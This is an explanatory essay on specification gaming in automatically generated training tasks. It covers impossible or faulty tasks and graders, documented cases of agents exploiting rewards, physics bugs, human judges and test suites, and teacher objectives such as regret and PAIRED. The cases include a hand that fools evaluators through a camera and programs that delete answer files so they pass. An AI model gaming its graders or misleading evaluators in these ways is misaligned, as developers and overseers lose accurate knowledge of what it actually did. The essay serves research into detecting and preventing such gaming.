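# Specification gaming in automatically generated tasks, and how to check such tasks

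## How a generated task can give a misleading score

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective of a task without achieving what the task's designer intended. Examples include a student copying a classmate's homework and a simulated robot arm flipping a block over to earn the reward for stacking it. Both come from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, who had gathered about 60 cases. Since then, programs have taken over much of the work of making the tasks that developers use to train and test AI systems. An AI system can game these tasks like any others. A generated task may also be impossible or wrongly marked, which makes the score misleading even when the system hasn't gamed the task.

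### What a task consists of

A task has an instruction or goal, a starting situation in an environment, and a grader. The environment is the simulated world, game or computer system in which the AI system (the agent) acts. The grader, which many papers call a verifier, is the program, test suite or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and found no standard terminology and no clear boundary between "environment" and "task".

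*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a model report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an example of a generated task. The goal is to plan a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou for a user who will not repeat any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The second day's spending also depends on the price of the hotel. If the room costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurants must together cost less than 350 yuan and have at least 4.0 stars each, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The environment is a database of cities, hotels and other travel information, with functions for searching it. The grader is a short program that checks the submitted itinerary against the constraints. Such a task is convenient for training because a plan that meets the constraints is much easier to check than to find. A language model built the whole task, including the lookup functions, the grader and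 a reference solution, which is a solution supplied with the task that its makers take to be correct.

Reinforcement learning turns the grader's scores into changes in the agent. The agent attempts the task, the grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In one widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, the agent makes a group of attempts at the same task. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give the weight of each attempt as

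A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the attempt's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group (the full formula adds a small constant to σ for numerical stability). Let a pass score 1 and a failure 0. If 4 attempts in 16 pass, each pass gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 get the same score, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

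The formula does not account for what the designer wanted. If fifteen honest attempts at an impossible task fail and a sixteenth passes by exploiting the grader, that attempt gets a weight of √15, or about 3.9, the largest possible in a group of sixteen.

### Four kinds of generator

A generator produces tasks or levels automatically. A level is one setting of an environment's adjustable parameters, such as one maze or one terrain. The simplest generator draws levels at random. For *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built 16 video games in which a program lays out each level afresh, because agents memorise levels. When they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, the agents overfitted badly to the small sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and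 on unseen ones. Random layout doesn't guarantee that a player can finish a level, though Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99% of theirs were solvable. *RLVE* (2025) applies the method to language models. People write the programs that generate endless problems at graded difficulty, which avoids the incorrect problems and graders a language model might write.

One weakness of random sampling is that blocks scattered over a grid seldom form walls, so an agent trained on such grids may never encounter anything like a maze. To address this, *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) trains a second system, the teacher, to choose the parameters, and rewards it according to how agents perform on the resulting level. The quality of the levels depends on this reward, since a teacher rewarded for the agent's failure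 will wall off the goal. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains language models as teachers that produce competition mathematics, code puzzles and software bugs. It counts a task as good if the task is valid and the agent in training solves it only some of the time.

A language model can also write the entire task as code. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) did this for command-line tasks, without human annotation. The model first writes the instruction and a hidden section that lists exact file contents and expected results. It then writes the definition of a container (an isolated, reproducible computer system) and tests of its starting state, with up to three rounds of correction. Next it writes tests of the finished state, and the pipeline confirms that these fail before any work begins. OpenAI's o3 model then tries the task 16 times, and the pipeline discards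 the task if every attempt fails. This last step removed about half the candidates and left 3,255. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a larger set of 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks, generated from a list of 100 scenario names.

In all these systems, programmed rules determine what happens after each action. A learned world model instead simulates an environment with a neural network that predicts what an agent would observe next. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that turns a text prompt into a scene that a user or an agent can move through at 24 frames per second. Google DeepMind tested the model with SIMA, its agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds. SIMA received a goal, and Genie 3 generated the consequences of SIMA's actions from its movements alone. Learned world models can produce varied environments without programming, even where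 the true rules are unknown or too complex to write down. But small inaccuracies accumulate from frame to frame, and in 2025 the worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. Grading is also harder because, as Li and colleagues point out, tests that run as code are of little use in an environment that consists of images.

### Why developers generate tasks

Tasks made by hand are expensive. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a single task, so 10,000 tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million. They also heard prices of around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product such as the office messaging service Slack. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter, and they cite a September 2025 news report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Investors have since continued to fund companies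 that build simulated workplaces or other training environments, including Bespoke Labs, which raised $40 million (Dina, 2026), and Plato, which raised $16 million (Stanciuc, 2026).

Developers also think the tasks matter more than the algorithm. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek says it used standard methods for the last stage of training and credits essentially all the gains to better synthetic data and environments. The company also trains its model to construct tasks and rewards it for the difficulty and correctness of each one, so the distinction between a teacher and a task-writing model is not sharp.

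The people Barber and Denain consulted were worried about quality. They named resistance to reward hacking, the usual term for specification gaming in reinforcement learning, as the most important property of an environment, and one founder said that achieving it took "many many iterations". A researcher complained of buggy, hastily generated copies of websites. Another founder distrusted any task with a pass rate of zero because it might be impossible. These people are unnamed, and many of them sell environments, so they have an interest in quality seeming hard to achieve. But buyers and sellers agreed that quality was a concern. A bad task wastes the computing used to train on it as well as its purchase price, and the company Mechanize estimates that this computing costs about $2,400 per task.

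### Where the score goes wrong

Krakovna and colleagues blame specification gaming on the specification, not on the learning algorithm, which does what its designers built it to do. They count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward. A language model that writes the instruction, the environment and the grader has therefore written the whole specification, and a mistake in any part can make the score misleading. Better learners make the problem worse because they find loopholes that weaker ones miss. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides some evidence of this. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

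A generated task may be impossible. For example, the instruction may name a file that does not exist, or the checkout button on a generated shopping site may do nothing. The agent then fails regardless of its ability, and its failure looks like any other in the results. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of tasks on model-written websites were feasible before repair.

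The grader may also be wrong, in either direction. A false pass is an attempt that the grader accepts although the agent did not do the intended task. A false failure is an attempt that counts as failed because of a fault in the task, the grader or the simulator, which includes every honest failure on an impossible task. If the program checking the Hangzhou itinerary left out the rule about stars, plans with bad restaurants would pass every time. If it instead required the exact restaurants in the reference solution, it would reject good plans. Such errors do not average out over many attempts. *VerifierBench* (2026) notes that a wrong grader can keep rewarding a violation or discarding a valid solution throughout training.

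Even when a task is possible, runs without errors and has a sound grader, the simulator's physics or its imitation of a company's software may differ from the real thing. An agent may exploit the difference, or it may learn a skill that is useless outside the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such faults to assumptions that designers did not know they were making.

Finally, the tasks may never include the situation in which the agent fails. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, always starting from the first and moving on after each success. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". Shuffling the levels showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. In their survey, Li and colleagues find established methods for checking that tasks run, have solutions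 and come with reliable graders, but only preliminary work on whether environments are varied enough or realistic.

A score can mislead because the agent exploited a fault or because the task did not test the behavior of interest. The agents in the fixed sequence had the second problem. They really did finish their early levels, so a better grader would not have changed their scores, and only different levels could expose them. When an agent games a task, its actions are the evidence, and someone who reads the record of the attempt may find it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes both problems. The experimenters put language models into small grid worlds with two scores, one visible to the model and a hidden one that tracked the designer's real aim. In several worlds the models gamed the task, doing well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one. In a world about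 whether an agent accepts interruption, the hidden score was high too, but only because the models had misunderstood the environment. They had not cheated, but the result did not show what they would do if they understood it.

An agent can also pass a task falsely without gaming it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these requests, but an agent that returns nothing also passes. Such an agent succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

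### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. A generator produces 1,000 tasks, of which 200 are impossible, and the agent makes one attempt at each. It solves 400 of the other 800, which leaves 600 wrong attempts. The grader rejects 40 of the 400 correct attempts and accepts 120 of the 600 wrong ones. In the table, the grader is assumed to accept one wrong attempt in five on both possible and impossible tasks.

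| Attempts | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong, task possible | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Wrong, task impossible | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The reported pass rate is 48% (480 in 1,000), close to the true rate of 50% on possible tasks (400 in 800). But 120 of the 480 passes, a quarter, are false. So are 200 of the 520 failures. In 40 of those the grader rejected a correct attempt, and in the other 160 the task was impossible.

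The headline rate looks right only because the errors happen to cancel. Fixing only the tasks or only the grader is still an improvement, but it moves the rate further from the true value. If the developer removes the impossible tasks and keeps the grader, the reported rate becomes 440 in 800, or 55%. If the developer perfects the grader and keeps the impossible tasks, it falls to 40%.

Training can also upset the balance. Suppose the agent trains on the original 1,000 tasks and learns only how to get more wrong attempts past the grader, 240 instead of 120. The reported rate rises from 48% to 60%, even though the agent still solves 400 tasks.

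## Recorded cases in simulated robots and games

Most of the well-known cases of specification gaming come from simulated robots and games, where an agent can easily make millions of attempts and people can watch the results. Two collections contain many of these cases. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind keeps a public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, to which anyone can submit a case. A copy from April 2024 has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. The other collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), contains 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm scores a population of candidate designs, copies the best ones with random changes, scores the copies, and repeats the process for many generations. The score, called fitness, plays the same role as reward in reinforcement learning.

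The faults lay in different parts of the tasks, and the repairs differed accordingly.

### Rewards

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and put it on another within 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements practically never produce one. So they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. The arm got 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the finished stack. The program counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, because they assumed it could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But at one stage the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned the grasping reward by flipping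 the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the point was on the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is flipped.

The flip was one of three such failures. In another, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the third, it picked the brick up properly but kept holding it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues eventually found a combination of rewards that worked, and the trained arm stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. They also found that the arm could learn from the final reward alone, without intermediate rewards, if each attempt started somewhere along a successful run, because it then came across finished stacks often enough. This removes the loopholes in the grasping reward but requires a person or a trained controller that can already do the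 task.

The final reward must also be specified carefully. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a full description of a stacked block would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Either condition is easy to leave out.

The boat in the racing game CoastRunners is probably the most famous case. Amodei and Clark described it at OpenAI in 2016. They wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, but it received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna's list has two older cases of the same kind. In 1998, Randlov and Alstrom rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it rode in circles around the goal. In work that Ng and colleagues published in 1999, a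 soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball stood next to the ball and vibrated.

All three agents could return to an earlier position and collect the same reward again. Krakovna and colleagues note that intermediate rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". To make them so, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), such as minus the distance left to the finish, and pays the agent for each move from s to s′

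F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor, at most 1, by which the agent discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, the payments around any loop add up to zero. A boat that gets 10 metres closer to the finish earns 10, and if it drifts back 10 metres it loses them again. The cyclist's reward had the first half of this rule without the second. The rule protects only against bad intermediate rewards, and does nothing for a final reward that is wrong in itself.

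Animals find such loopholes too. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from CSET at Georgetown University, describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler gave it fish for bringing in trash. The dolphin hid trash in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces, exchanging each one for a fish.

Repairing a reward can open a new loophole. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, and scored those on land by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but the creatures grew tall and stiff and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep going. Sims fixed this with one repair, letting each creature settle before the scoring began so that it could not gain speed by falling. Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some got a high score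 by being towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, but this score did not require the creature to leave the ground either. Some creatures now did almost ten times better, which looked like excellent jumping until Krcah watched them. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they toppled head first so that the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

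### Physics

To evolve swimming creatures, Sims at first used Euler's method, the simplest way to advance a simulation through time. It calculates speeds and forces at the start of each small time step and treats them as constant until the next. This is accurate enough for slow movement, but the errors add up when movement is fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts so rapidly that the accumulated error drove them through the water at unrealistic speed. Others, bred for jumping, knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims patched these faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the intended physics.

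Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The designers had overlooked that a robot could change the time step by changing its body. The robots shrank to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program checked for a collision. The program corrected this with an upward force, and a robot that kept sinking and bouncing back could vibrate its way across the floor. Lehman and colleagues list three repairs: more damping on contact with the ground, a larger minimum body, and a different rule for the time step.

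The walker that slid along the ground comes from a 2019 video by Code Bullet. It was a roughly human-shaped figure made of blocks that had to learn to walk. It hooked one leg into the other, and the physics engine responded to the overlap with forces that pushed the figure along on its side. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases matter outside simulators too, because designers also make unnoticed assumptions about real systems. For example, the designers of a program that optimises city traffic might assume that the routing software has no security holes. Agents have also exploited learned simulators, including a neural network's imitation of a game like Doom.

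An unexpected change in how quickly evolution finds solutions can also reveal a fault in the simulator. In 1997 Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design the control of a brake that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Suspicious of this, Feldt found nothing wrong with the algorithm and then checked the simulator, where very large forces overflowed the computer's number format and came out as zero. The best controllers braked so violently that the simulator registered no force, and they received a perfect score for protecting the pilot. When Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved control of a simulated robot arm, evolution suddenly took five times as long as before, because a new version of the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow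 round so that the whole robot turned, so checking only whether it reached them would not have revealed the fault.

### Judges

Where success is hard to define in code, designers can ask people to judge it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used this method to train a simulated hand to grasp an object. Human evaluators watched the hand through a camera, and their feedback trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts what people will approve of. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from where the evaluators sat. Krakovna and colleagues suggest correcting faults in a reward model with further feedback, but here the evaluators would have needed a second camera view to correct the mistake, because they could not see the gap between the hand and the object from the first.

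Extra feedback is more useful when people judge correctly but the model has learned the wrong thing from them. Krakovna's list includes several such cases from Atari games, reported by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018. In one, the model rewarded shots that narrowly missed a spider, and in another it rewarded actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but did not. Singh (2019) trained a network to recognise pictures of a finished task, in which a green object stands on a red marker, and used its estimated probability of success as the reward. The robot found a peculiar way of moving its arm that raised the estimate to 1.0 while the object was somewhere else. The network had not been trained on pictures of failures like this one.

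### Tests and opponents

GenProg repairs faulty programs by making random changes to their code and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program, the tests checked that the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained nothing out of order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same items as the input.

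In a second experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, but when the experimenters read the code, they saw that the programs were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and without them the comparison gave full marks to every program in the population. Most of the programs that falsely passed had therefore done nothing unusual, and examining one of them alone would not have revealed the exploit. In a third project, the experimenters limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg wrote programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none. The experimenters stopped these exploits by changing the score or forbidding the behaviour.

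When an agent succeeds by winning, its opponent can also be part of the grader. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One student entered an evolved neural network that could choose extremely distant squares, and it won many games by opening with such a move. The other programs expanded their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. The network had not become better at tic-tac-toe, and the trick would have failed against an opponent that stored only the occupied squares.

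Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that learn during their lifetime which objects are food and which are poison. They were surprised that some of the best networks had hardly any connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could get everything right by reversing its last result. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem.

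Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so a fair share of them passed the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking copying rates along each line of descent, deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestor.

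### Hide-and-seek

In these cases the task stayed the same until a person changed it. Competing agents change the task as they learn, because each side's new skill is a new problem for the other. Researchers call such a sequence of problems an autocurriculum. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI studied one in a hide-and-seek game with simulated physics (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019).

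Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and walls that a program lays out at random. An agent can move, grab an object, or lock an object so that only the agent's team can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96. After that, the hiders get +1 for each step when all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite, with no separate reward for using boxes or ramps.

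Baker and colleagues saw six phases. The table gives roughly how many games had been played when each began. The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps up to the shelters and jump in |
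| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to the shelters |
| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

The researchers expected the fourth phase to be the last. The fifth, which they named box surfing, depends on a quirk in the simulator. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground, and anything it has grabbed moves with it. A locked ramp will not move, but a seeker can still climb it. The seeker drags a box next to the ramp, walks up, and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box beneath it, rides it to the shelter, and jumps inside. A person standing on a box could not drag it along this way, because their feet would push back against any force their hands applied.

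Baker and colleagues did not remove the quirk. The hiders responded to it by locking the boxes, but this was only a partial defence. Their average reward kept falling afterwards, probably because one or two hiders often do not have time to lock every box.

Some of the other tricks were less welcome. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three that OpenAI described:

- Hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it without end, unless the researchers penalised leaving the play area. In the final version, going too far outside an 18-metre square costs an agent 10 points.
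- Hiders used faults in the contact physics to push the ramps out of the play area altogether.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at just the right angle and launched themselves upwards.

OpenAI wrote that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which seekers collect food pellets and hiders lose whatever the seekers gain. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the first half of the game, when the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The rules froze the seekers but let other players push them, so this required no fault in the physics. The researchers had added a penalty for hiders who stayed near the walls, and the hiders still trapped the seekers under every version of it they tried. Compared with the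 original penalty, the behavior took half as much training to appear with no penalty and twice as much with a penalty throughout the game.

The hide-and-seek results suggest caution about environments that seem free of exploits, because a weak learner, or a strong one trained on uniform levels, can miss a fault in the simulator. Box surfing appeared only after the first 110 million games, by which point everyone thought the agents had finished learning. Runs with much smaller training batches did not even reach the fourth phase. When Baker and colleagues made the levels less varied by removing the random walls, the agents went through only four phases, or two if each team also had only one member.

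### How much the cases prove

The cases show that these faults occur and that competent people make them. The evidence for many of the individual cases is good. Lehman and colleagues got their anecdotes from the researchers who witnessed the events, and made those researchers co-authors. The evidence in Krakovna's list is more mixed. Most entries cite a paper or a video, but one relies on a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back, and another relies on a comment in an online forum. The two collections overlap, as 14 of the 62 entries on Krakovna's list come from Lehman and colleagues.

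Neither collection measures how common gaming is. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and picked the best. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Drawing on experience rather than measurement, Lehman and colleagues believe that digital evolution probably surprises its users most often by exposing a gap between what they meant to select for and what they did select for. They suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised, but this would also miss anything the researchers had failed to notice.

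Funny stories spread, so the collections contain more of them than a fair sample would. But Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually fix the fault and report only the experiment that worked, so many cases go unpublished. Exploits that look like competence are the most likely to be missing. A creature that falls over instead of walking is obvious, but if an agent gains 5% from a small error in the friction, people will probably think it is just a slightly better agent. Faults can also go unnoticed for a long time. A team at the University of Freiburg trained an agent on the Atari game Q\*bert, and it found a sequence of moves after which the first level never ended and the points kept coming. The record score rose from about 24,000 to almost a million. People had played the game for decades, and developers who had worked on another version of it did not know of the bug.

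The size of Krakovna's list doesn't show whether gaming is becoming more common either. The list had about 60 cases in 2020 and 62 four years later, which clearly doesn't mean that gaming had almost stopped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents these early cases as the simple beginning of a development that has since reached deliberate cheating and coordinated cyberattacks by AI systems. It also calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models game their tasks more often, even though their exploits have become more sophisticated.

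The collections do give a good record of how people found the faults. These people watched the agent, read the code it had produced, or distrusted a score that was too good. They could do this because each person had only one or a few tasks and knew them thoroughly. A developer with 10,000 generated tasks has not read most of them, let alone watched an agent attempt each one.

### Exploits and welcome surprises

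Krakovna and colleagues explain why someone who develops learning algorithms might see these cases as successes. Such a developer uses Atari games to test whether an algorithm can reach a high score, and it doesn't matter whether the score comes from a loophole. On this view, an exploit like the Q\*bert agent's is a good sign, because the algorithm has found a solution that nobody told it about.

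The same ability that lets an agent find loopholes also lets it find good solutions that people have missed. The standard example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place it at one end of a spectrum and the flipped Lego block at the other, and they admit they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

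Collections of these cases differ on what counts as specification gaming. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. The circuit worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature, and it got worse when Thompson switched off parts that were not connected to the main circuit. Krakovna's list includes it as specification gaming, while Lehman and colleagues put it among the legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. Both classifications are defensible, because a manufacturer could not sell the circuit, but Thompson had learned from it that evolution can use physical effects that a human designer would ignore.

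Surprise is therefore weak evidence of gaming. Babak Hodjat evolved a set of rules for forwarding the right one of several input signals, but the set seemed to have too few rules to work. Hodjat suspected a scoring error and tested the rules on every possible input. They were correct each time because they used the order in which the system evaluated them. Hodjat could rule out an error because the problem was small enough to test completely and had clear correct answers.

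The hide-and-seek experiment did not meet the second condition. Baker and colleagues count box surfing among the six strategies that show their agents learning to use tools. Later in the same paper, they give it as an example of agents exploiting small inaccuracies in the environment, and call for ways to generate environments without such behaviour. They could welcome box surfing because their aim was to see what competition would produce. If they had wanted a robot that could move boxes in a warehouse, it would have been a false pass.

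## Choosing what the level generator is rewarded for

In unsupervised environment design, a term from Dennis and colleagues, a teacher automatically chooses training levels so that the agent in training, called the student, learns to cope with levels it has never seen. The student tries to maximize its return, the total reward from an attempt, usually with later rewards discounted. The right reward for the teacher is less obvious, and every objective researchers have tried fails on some kind of level.

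### Four objectives on four levels

If a student earns 1 for solving a level and 0 for failing, its expected return on that level is its success rate, p.

| Level | Student's return (p) | Best possible return | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved 30% of the time | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Solvable, never yet solved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

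The simplest teacher has no objective and draws levels at random, which is equivalent to giving every level the same score. The levels don't get harder as the student improves. If most of them are impossible or already mastered, the student spends most of its time on attempts that teach it little.

A teacher can instead look for weaknesses by minimising the student's return, so that a level scores −p. This gives the same score to the impossible level and the solvable one that the student has never solved, and impossible levels are usually easier to make. Dennis and colleagues tried this on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with a teacher that applied extra forces to the robot's joints. Over 300 rounds of training, they raised the limit on these forces from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. Once the limit reached full strength, the teacher kept the robot's reward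 at zero for the rest of training.

Regret is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the student gets there. For a level θ,

Regret(θ) = U(best policy on θ) − U(student on θ)

where U is the expected return and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Regret ranks the four levels as a designer would want, with the unsolved but solvable level at the top and the impossible and mastered levels at the bottom. But it depends on the best possible return, which the teacher usually doesn't know.

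Learnability needs only the student's success rate:

Learnability(θ) = p(1 − p)

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) takes this score from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues interpret p as the chance that the student has a success to learn from, and 1 − p as its room for improvement. The product, p(1 − p), is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result. In group relative policy optimisation, the algorithm described at the start, σ² is therefore the learnability measured within the group. The drawback is that the unsolved but solvable level scores zero, like the impossible one. The score is also symmetric, so a level that the student solves 5% of the time ranks no higher than one it solves 95% of the time.

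The table applies only if the grader is right. Suppose a level is impossible, but the grader accepts an exploit that succeeds in half of the student's attempts. The measured success rate is 0.5 and the learnability is 0.25, the highest possible, so a teacher that maximises learnability would supply more levels with the same fault. Regret has a similar problem, because the best achievable return on the level now comes from cheating.

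### What regret promises

Dennis and colleagues preferred regret because of a result from game theory. If the teacher and student reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the student's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. If every success is also worth clearly more than every failure, and some policy solves every solvable level, the student will solve every solvable level.

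Two of their examples show why the other objectives don't guarantee this. In one, a policy returns 0 on both of two levels, while another returns 100 on the first and −1 on the second, where success is impossible. Judged by worst result, the policy that never succeeds is better, with 0 against −1. The other example has five levels, and a return of 75 or more counts as success. One policy returns 75 on every level, while each of five others returns 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. With random levels, these five look better because they average 80, although each fails a level it could have solved. Judged by regret, the first policy is better because it never falls more than 25 short of the best return, while each of the others falls 100 short on one level.

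The guarantee holds only at equilibrium, and training may never reach it. It also applies to true regret, which a teacher could calculate only if it already had the best policy for every level.

### PAIRED

The method that Dennis and colleagues built, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), replaces the unknown best policy with a second student. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, and the antagonist provides the comparison. One round of training goes as follows:

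1. The teacher builds a level. In the main maze experiments it had 169 free tiles. It placed the start, then the goal, and then took 50 turns at placing walls.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at the level.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The teacher and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.
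5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates all three, and the teacher builds the next level.

In some runs the two students trained on the ordinary maze reward instead of regret, and this led to more complex behaviour, probably because the regret signal was noisy.

The teacher gets no reward for a level that neither student can solve, so it isn't rewarded for walling off the goal. Its reward also favors starting with easy levels. The reward for solving a maze was 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). Suppose the protagonist fails two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in 10 of the 250 steps allowed and the other in 100. The estimated regret is 0.964 for the first maze and 0.64 for the second. The teacher therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, and must find a harder one once the protagonist has learned to solve it.

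In 2020 this seemed to work well. On a hand-designed labyrinth unseen in training, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose teacher minimised return and none for agents trained on random levels. On a harder maze the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. But *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that PAIRED did about as well as random sampling on standard mazes. In that study, agents trained on random levels succeeded in between 38% and 51% of attempts at three labyrinths, so random sampling is a stronger competitor than the 2020 results suggested.

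The estimate is wrong when both students fail a solvable level, because the level scores zero and looks impossible although its true regret is 1. Mead and colleagues showed this with mazes in which a locked door may block the way, so the agent must first fetch a key. The antagonist had trained on the same levels as the protagonist and was just as unlikely to have learned to use a key. The teacher therefore got little reward for building mazes that required one, and the protagonist did extremely poorly on test mazes that did.

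The same problem can stop training at the start. Dennis and colleagues also tried a teacher that filled in the grid one tile at a time. Before it had learned anything, it probably built mostly impossible mazes, on which both students scored zero, so it received no signal to help it improve. The longest mazes its students learned to solve had shortest paths averaging about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual teacher. Dennis and colleagues advise designers to make sure even an untrained teacher produces some feasible levels.

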